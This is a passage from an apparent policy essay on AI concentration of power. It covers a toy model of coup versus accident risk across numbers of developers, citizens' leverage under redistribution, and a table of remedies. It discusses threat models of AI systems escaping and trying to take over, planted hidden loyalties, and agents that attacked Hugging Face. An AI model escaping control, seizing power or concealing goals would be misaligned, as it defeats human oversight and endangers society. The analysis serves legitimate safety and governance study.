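Forethought considers a coup much more likely if one project has all the best AI. But each additional developer adds a competitor to the race and another place where a dangerous system could escape. Kulveit's co-author guessed that a single national project would probably reduce racing and misuse. Such a project might also make a coup easier, leave citizens weaker against the state, and give society less practice at protecting itself.

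A simple model shows how these effects could balance. Suppose a single developer creates a 10% yearly risk of a coup, each additional developer halves that risk, and each developer has a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophic accident. In a harsher version, competition makes everyone careless, so each developer's yearly accident risk is 1% multiplied by the number of developers.

| Developers | Risk of a coup | Risk of either disaster, steady care | Risk of either disaster, care falls with competition |
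|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 5% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 5.4% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 5.1% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 9.6% | 65.1% |

The safest number is four in one version and two in the other. With different invented figures it could be one or twenty, so we can't use the model to choose a number. It does show how people who agree that both dangers are real can still disagree about centralization, because they may have different guesses about how quickly competition reduces care.

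Drago and Laine add in a footnote that an AI system that escapes and tries to take over will find this harder when everyone else has capable AI too. More developers could then reduce the damage from each accident, even as accidents became more frequent. They accept that this depends on the escaped system not improving itself too quickly. If it could surpass everyone else within days, the priority would be never to create it, and every extra developer would add to the risk.

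Separating who develops AI from who can use it may avoid part of the conflict. Three carefully inspected companies could give courts, opposition parties and foreign allies access to the same models as the government. That would spread some power without adding a competitor. The arrangement would need legal protection, since a company that grants access can also withdraw it, as happened to Cursor. Open models can't be withdrawn like this, but nobody can reliably keep safeguards on them.

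Resilience makes this choice less painful. A hospital with backup power and a well-defended network is less vulnerable to a hacker using an open model. Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation could therefore let society keep more of the benefits of openness. Drago and Laine put catastrophe prevention first in their plan because they think safer societies will feel less need to centralize.

### Does sharing the money also share the power?

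If AI takes most jobs, money from the state is the obvious replacement for wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

The balance of power between citizens and their government could shift considerably. Suppose citizens supply 60% of a government's revenue. If they all stop working and paying taxes for a month, the government loses about 5% of its yearly revenue. If they supply only 5% of its revenue, the same strike costs it about 0.4%. A citizen who depends entirely on monthly government payments loses about 8% of a year's income each time the government withholds one.

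Kulveit and colleagues don't test this argument about incentives. The closest evidence, from states that depend on oil revenue, is mixed. Many retired people in democracies depend on public pensions without losing their political influence, but they can vote, and the governments that pay them still rely on other people's work. Nobody has been able to study whether votes alone would be enough to preserve that influence.

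The form of the payment probably matters. A monthly allowance that the government sets each year gives officials the most leverage. The public fund that Drago and Laine suggest would have to pay out a fixed percentage, so a government would need to change the law to punish people by cutting their payments. Tom Davidson's proposal would give citizens shares in their own names, which would be even harder to take back. All of these depend on courts that will rule against the government and police who will enforce the ruling.

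That is a reason to set them up while governments still need their voters. When discussing how to prolong people's economic relevance, Drago and Laine cite Huang and Manning (2025), who argue for acting before AGI instead of relying on redistribution afterward.

Redistribution is still worthwhile. People who can't afford food have very little influence, and a family with a secure income can at least take the time to organize, complain or sue. But an income doesn't restore the influence people had because they were needed, so redistribution would have to be combined with measures that give citizens some other leverage over the state.

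### Which remedies help against which threat?

Almost none of these remedies have been tried at a large enough scale to matter. The table compares them by how they are supposed to work.

| Remedy | AI takeover | Power grab by people | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps most, if it succeeds in time | Can expose hidden loyalties, but also makes a ruler's AI more obedient | Helps only where misaligned AI contributes |
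| Halt | Prevents it while the halt lasts | Blocks more capable tools, but gives governments more control | Leaves existing AI in use |
| Deterrence | May delay a reckless project | Aimed at foreign bids for dominance, not at coups at home | Little effect, and may encourage military automation |
| Loyalty audits and rules for official AI | The same audits may find hidden goals | Helps most | Little effect |
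| Wider access to capable AI | Helps if a takeover would be slow, but adds chances for accidents | Removes one group's exclusive advantage | Keeps more people competitive for a time |
| Tools that keep workers useful | Little effect | Keeps more people in jobs where they can refuse | Slows it |
| Payments or public ownership | Little effect | May give a ruler another means of control | Protects income more than influence |
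| Limits on what AI may decide or own | Leaves fewer systems to exploit | Keeps some human officials in place | Temporary help, if rivals adopt them too |
| Resilience | Can contain a limited failure | Helps if courts and armies stay independent | Helps if the institutions doing the repairs aren't drifting |
| Transparency about AI use | May reveal unauthorized activity | May reveal secret projects | Shows where people are losing their role |

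Hadshar singled out transparency about who is using which AI, and with how much computing power, as a good candidate for helping against power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse. The last two count as drift in the table. She didn't list AI takeover, but transparency might help there too.

Better records of what AI systems were doing might have exposed the agents that attacked Hugging Face sooner. They could also show a legislature that an executive was using thousands of chips for a project no one else knew about. They would have let citizens in the imagined country watch the ministries hand over one decision after another while the treasury still needed their taxes.

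Hadshar suggested investigating transparency, and these three cases need different information. Computing records might miss a secret loyalty that took little extra training to plant. They would also give little information about whether an official reads the AI's advice before signing it. Detailed public records could help a rival country choose what to sabotage, so some would have to go to inspectors or a legislative committee instead. In every case, someone must also be able to act on the records. A court can stop an illegal project if it learns about it in time, but citizens who discover that their government no longer needs them may have only their votes.
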